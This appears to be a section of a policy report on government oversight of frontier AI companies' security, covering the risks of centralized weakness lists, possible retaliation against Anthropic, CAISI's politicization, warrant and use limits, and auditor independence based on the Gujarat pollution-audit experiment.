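If one government office holds copies of every developer's list of weaknesses, a hostile state could steal them all in a single break-in. Suppose the state has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the list from each of five developers. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that it gets all five lists in the same year is about 1 in 3 million. If the government office is as hard to break into as a developer, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. Officials could avoid most of this added risk by reading the lists on the companies' own machines and taking away only a verdict. A law could also require an agency to delete its files when its authority ends.

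### What officials could do with their access

Officials with access to a developer's customer systems could read private conversations, and they might pass one company's research secrets to another, deliberately or not. Tours of duty make such leaks more likely, because an examiner who spends two years inside OpenAI may then take a job at Google. A temporary ban on joining a rival afterwards would help, but it would make the examiner's job harder to fill.

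Companies also fear that officials who dislike them will use security findings to punish them or to win an unrelated dispute. No public case from 2026 shows officials misusing information from monitoring an AI company's security, since there is little such monitoring yet. But several disputes show how the government has used other powers over the same companies.

### Anthropic's two disputes with the administration

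In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier's contract, should govern how the military uses the tools it buys, and said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by a legal institute that is highly critical of the administration.

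The Pentagon had a reasonable case for buying from someone else if it disliked the terms. Its designation went further by using a security label against a company in a contract dispute. Of the 2026 disputes, this one best supports the fear of retaliation. It also shows that a company can challenge the government in court, although a smaller developer might not survive long enough to win.

The second dispute began on June 12, when the Commerce Department used its power over exports to tell Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The Brennan Center says the department apparently acted because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury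 Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models.

Officials said the order responded to a real danger, and one told Axios that a colleague involved was "fixing a problem". Critics asked whether the quarrel with the Pentagon had influenced the order, and the administration's allies denied that it had. The public evidence does not settle the question. Transformer reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so Anthropic was not the only company to face sudden intervention. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, which would be unlikely if the administration were coordinating a campaign against the company.

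The episode is more damaging to the government's claim to competence. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its director briefed officials, or at least received a briefing, on what the model could do. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a power struggle among presidential advisers, in which the government's own testers had little influence. If officials can set aside expert findings on a model, they can do the same with findings on a company's security.

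In April, the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director of CAISI. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Developers would have trouble trusting an inspector whose job depended on which companies the White House favored.

### Unpublished rules and a request to stop research

By mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Conner asks who has access to it and whether it prevents American developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that lawmakers had already criticized an "ad-hoc" strategy in August.

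Some secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do well on them, and a hostile state could learn from them which abilities worried the government most. But neither reason applies to rules about which companies the framework covers, what officials may demand, and how a company can appeal. Banks know what powers their examiners have, even though the examiners' reports are confidential.

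Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, also raised concerns about this secrecy in June, after reports that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results. In a letter to the White House, he supported a strong role for the NSA but asked that CAISI be allowed to keep publishing as far as possible (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide when developers see classified assessments of their models' hacking abilities. A company could therefore face restrictions based on test results it had never seen.

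In the most recent dispute, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic in early December to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. On December 5 they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

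The NSA has good reason to be careful, because a leaked method for breaking encryption could expose government and private communications before anyone could replace the affected systems. But breaking codes is also part of the agency's job, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for its own use even when fixing it would make the public safer. As far as is publicly known, this was only a request. A developer that relied on the NSA to guard its networks, or had the agency's staff in its offices, would find a similar request much harder to refuse.

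### Limits on what officials may do

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Courts make exceptions for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms and liquor, but frontier AI has no such history. An agency can get an inspection warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every frontier developer twice a year. A warrant requirement would not slow routine inspections much, but it would make it harder to send inspectors only to a company that had annoyed the president.

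Officials do not need a warrant to monitor a company's systems if the company consents. But that consent is less voluntary when the same government can block the company's exports or cancel its contracts. It also covers only what the company has a right to share, and customers have not agreed to let officials read their conversations. A monitoring agreement could require a separate court order for anything in customer systems.

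A limit on use would let officials apply what they learn only to security. The 2015 sharing law already protects threat information this way, and Congress could extend that protection to everything a monitor sees. But it is hard to prove why an official acted. The limit also would not have prevented either of Anthropic's disputes, because the Pentagon acted on a contract disagreement and the Commerce Department apparently acted on a tip.

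Separating the officials who help companies from those who punish them would do more to encourage candor. CAISI and the bureau that issued the export order both belong to the Commerce Department, so a developer that shows CAISI a weakness has to trust that CAISI will not tell the bureau. Congress could move CAISI to another department, and some House members have discussed Energy, War or State. But if CAISI could never share what it learned with enforcers, it could do nothing when a company ignored a dangerous weakness. It could be allowed to warn them in a narrow set of cases, such as when an intruder can already reach the model's weights.

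The administration has been moving CAISI closer to political decision-makers instead. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press found that some people welcomed the change because it could bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and changes to the findings would be hard to detect now that the center no longer publishes its reports.

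Regular reports to Congress could replace some of that lost openness. Officials could list every inspection, every demand for data and every use of a finding outside security work, and put the details of weaknesses in a classified section that only a few members could read. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress were instead writing letters to ask why CAISI had gone quiet. Reports cannot stop an abuse in progress, but they give officials a reason not to order a politically motivated inspection, because the other party will read about it.

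### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

Private auditors have no power to block exports or label a company a security risk, so using them avoids many of the fears about government monitoring. The White House Accord relies on them, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

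The licensed auditors in the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would not fully solve this problem. Developers would not have to follow their recommendations, and licensing does not change who chooses and pays the auditor.

The evidence that this matters is good, but it comes from other fields. The payment card scans are one example. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) ran a more direct test in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

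The researchers changed the arrangement for a random selection of plants for two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also rewarded auditors for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, it is unclear how much each one contributed.

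No comparable experiment seems to exist for AI security, where an auditor's mistakes are harder to catch. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but two skilled teams testing the same network may find different ways in. A regulator could still copy much of the Gujarat design by collecting a fee from each developer, assigning an auditor from an approved list, and sending government testers to repeat part of the work at random. With only about five developers and few qualified firms, an auditor assigned to Anthropic one year might well be assigned to OpenAI the next. Auditors would therefore need the same rules against leaks to rivals as government inspectors.
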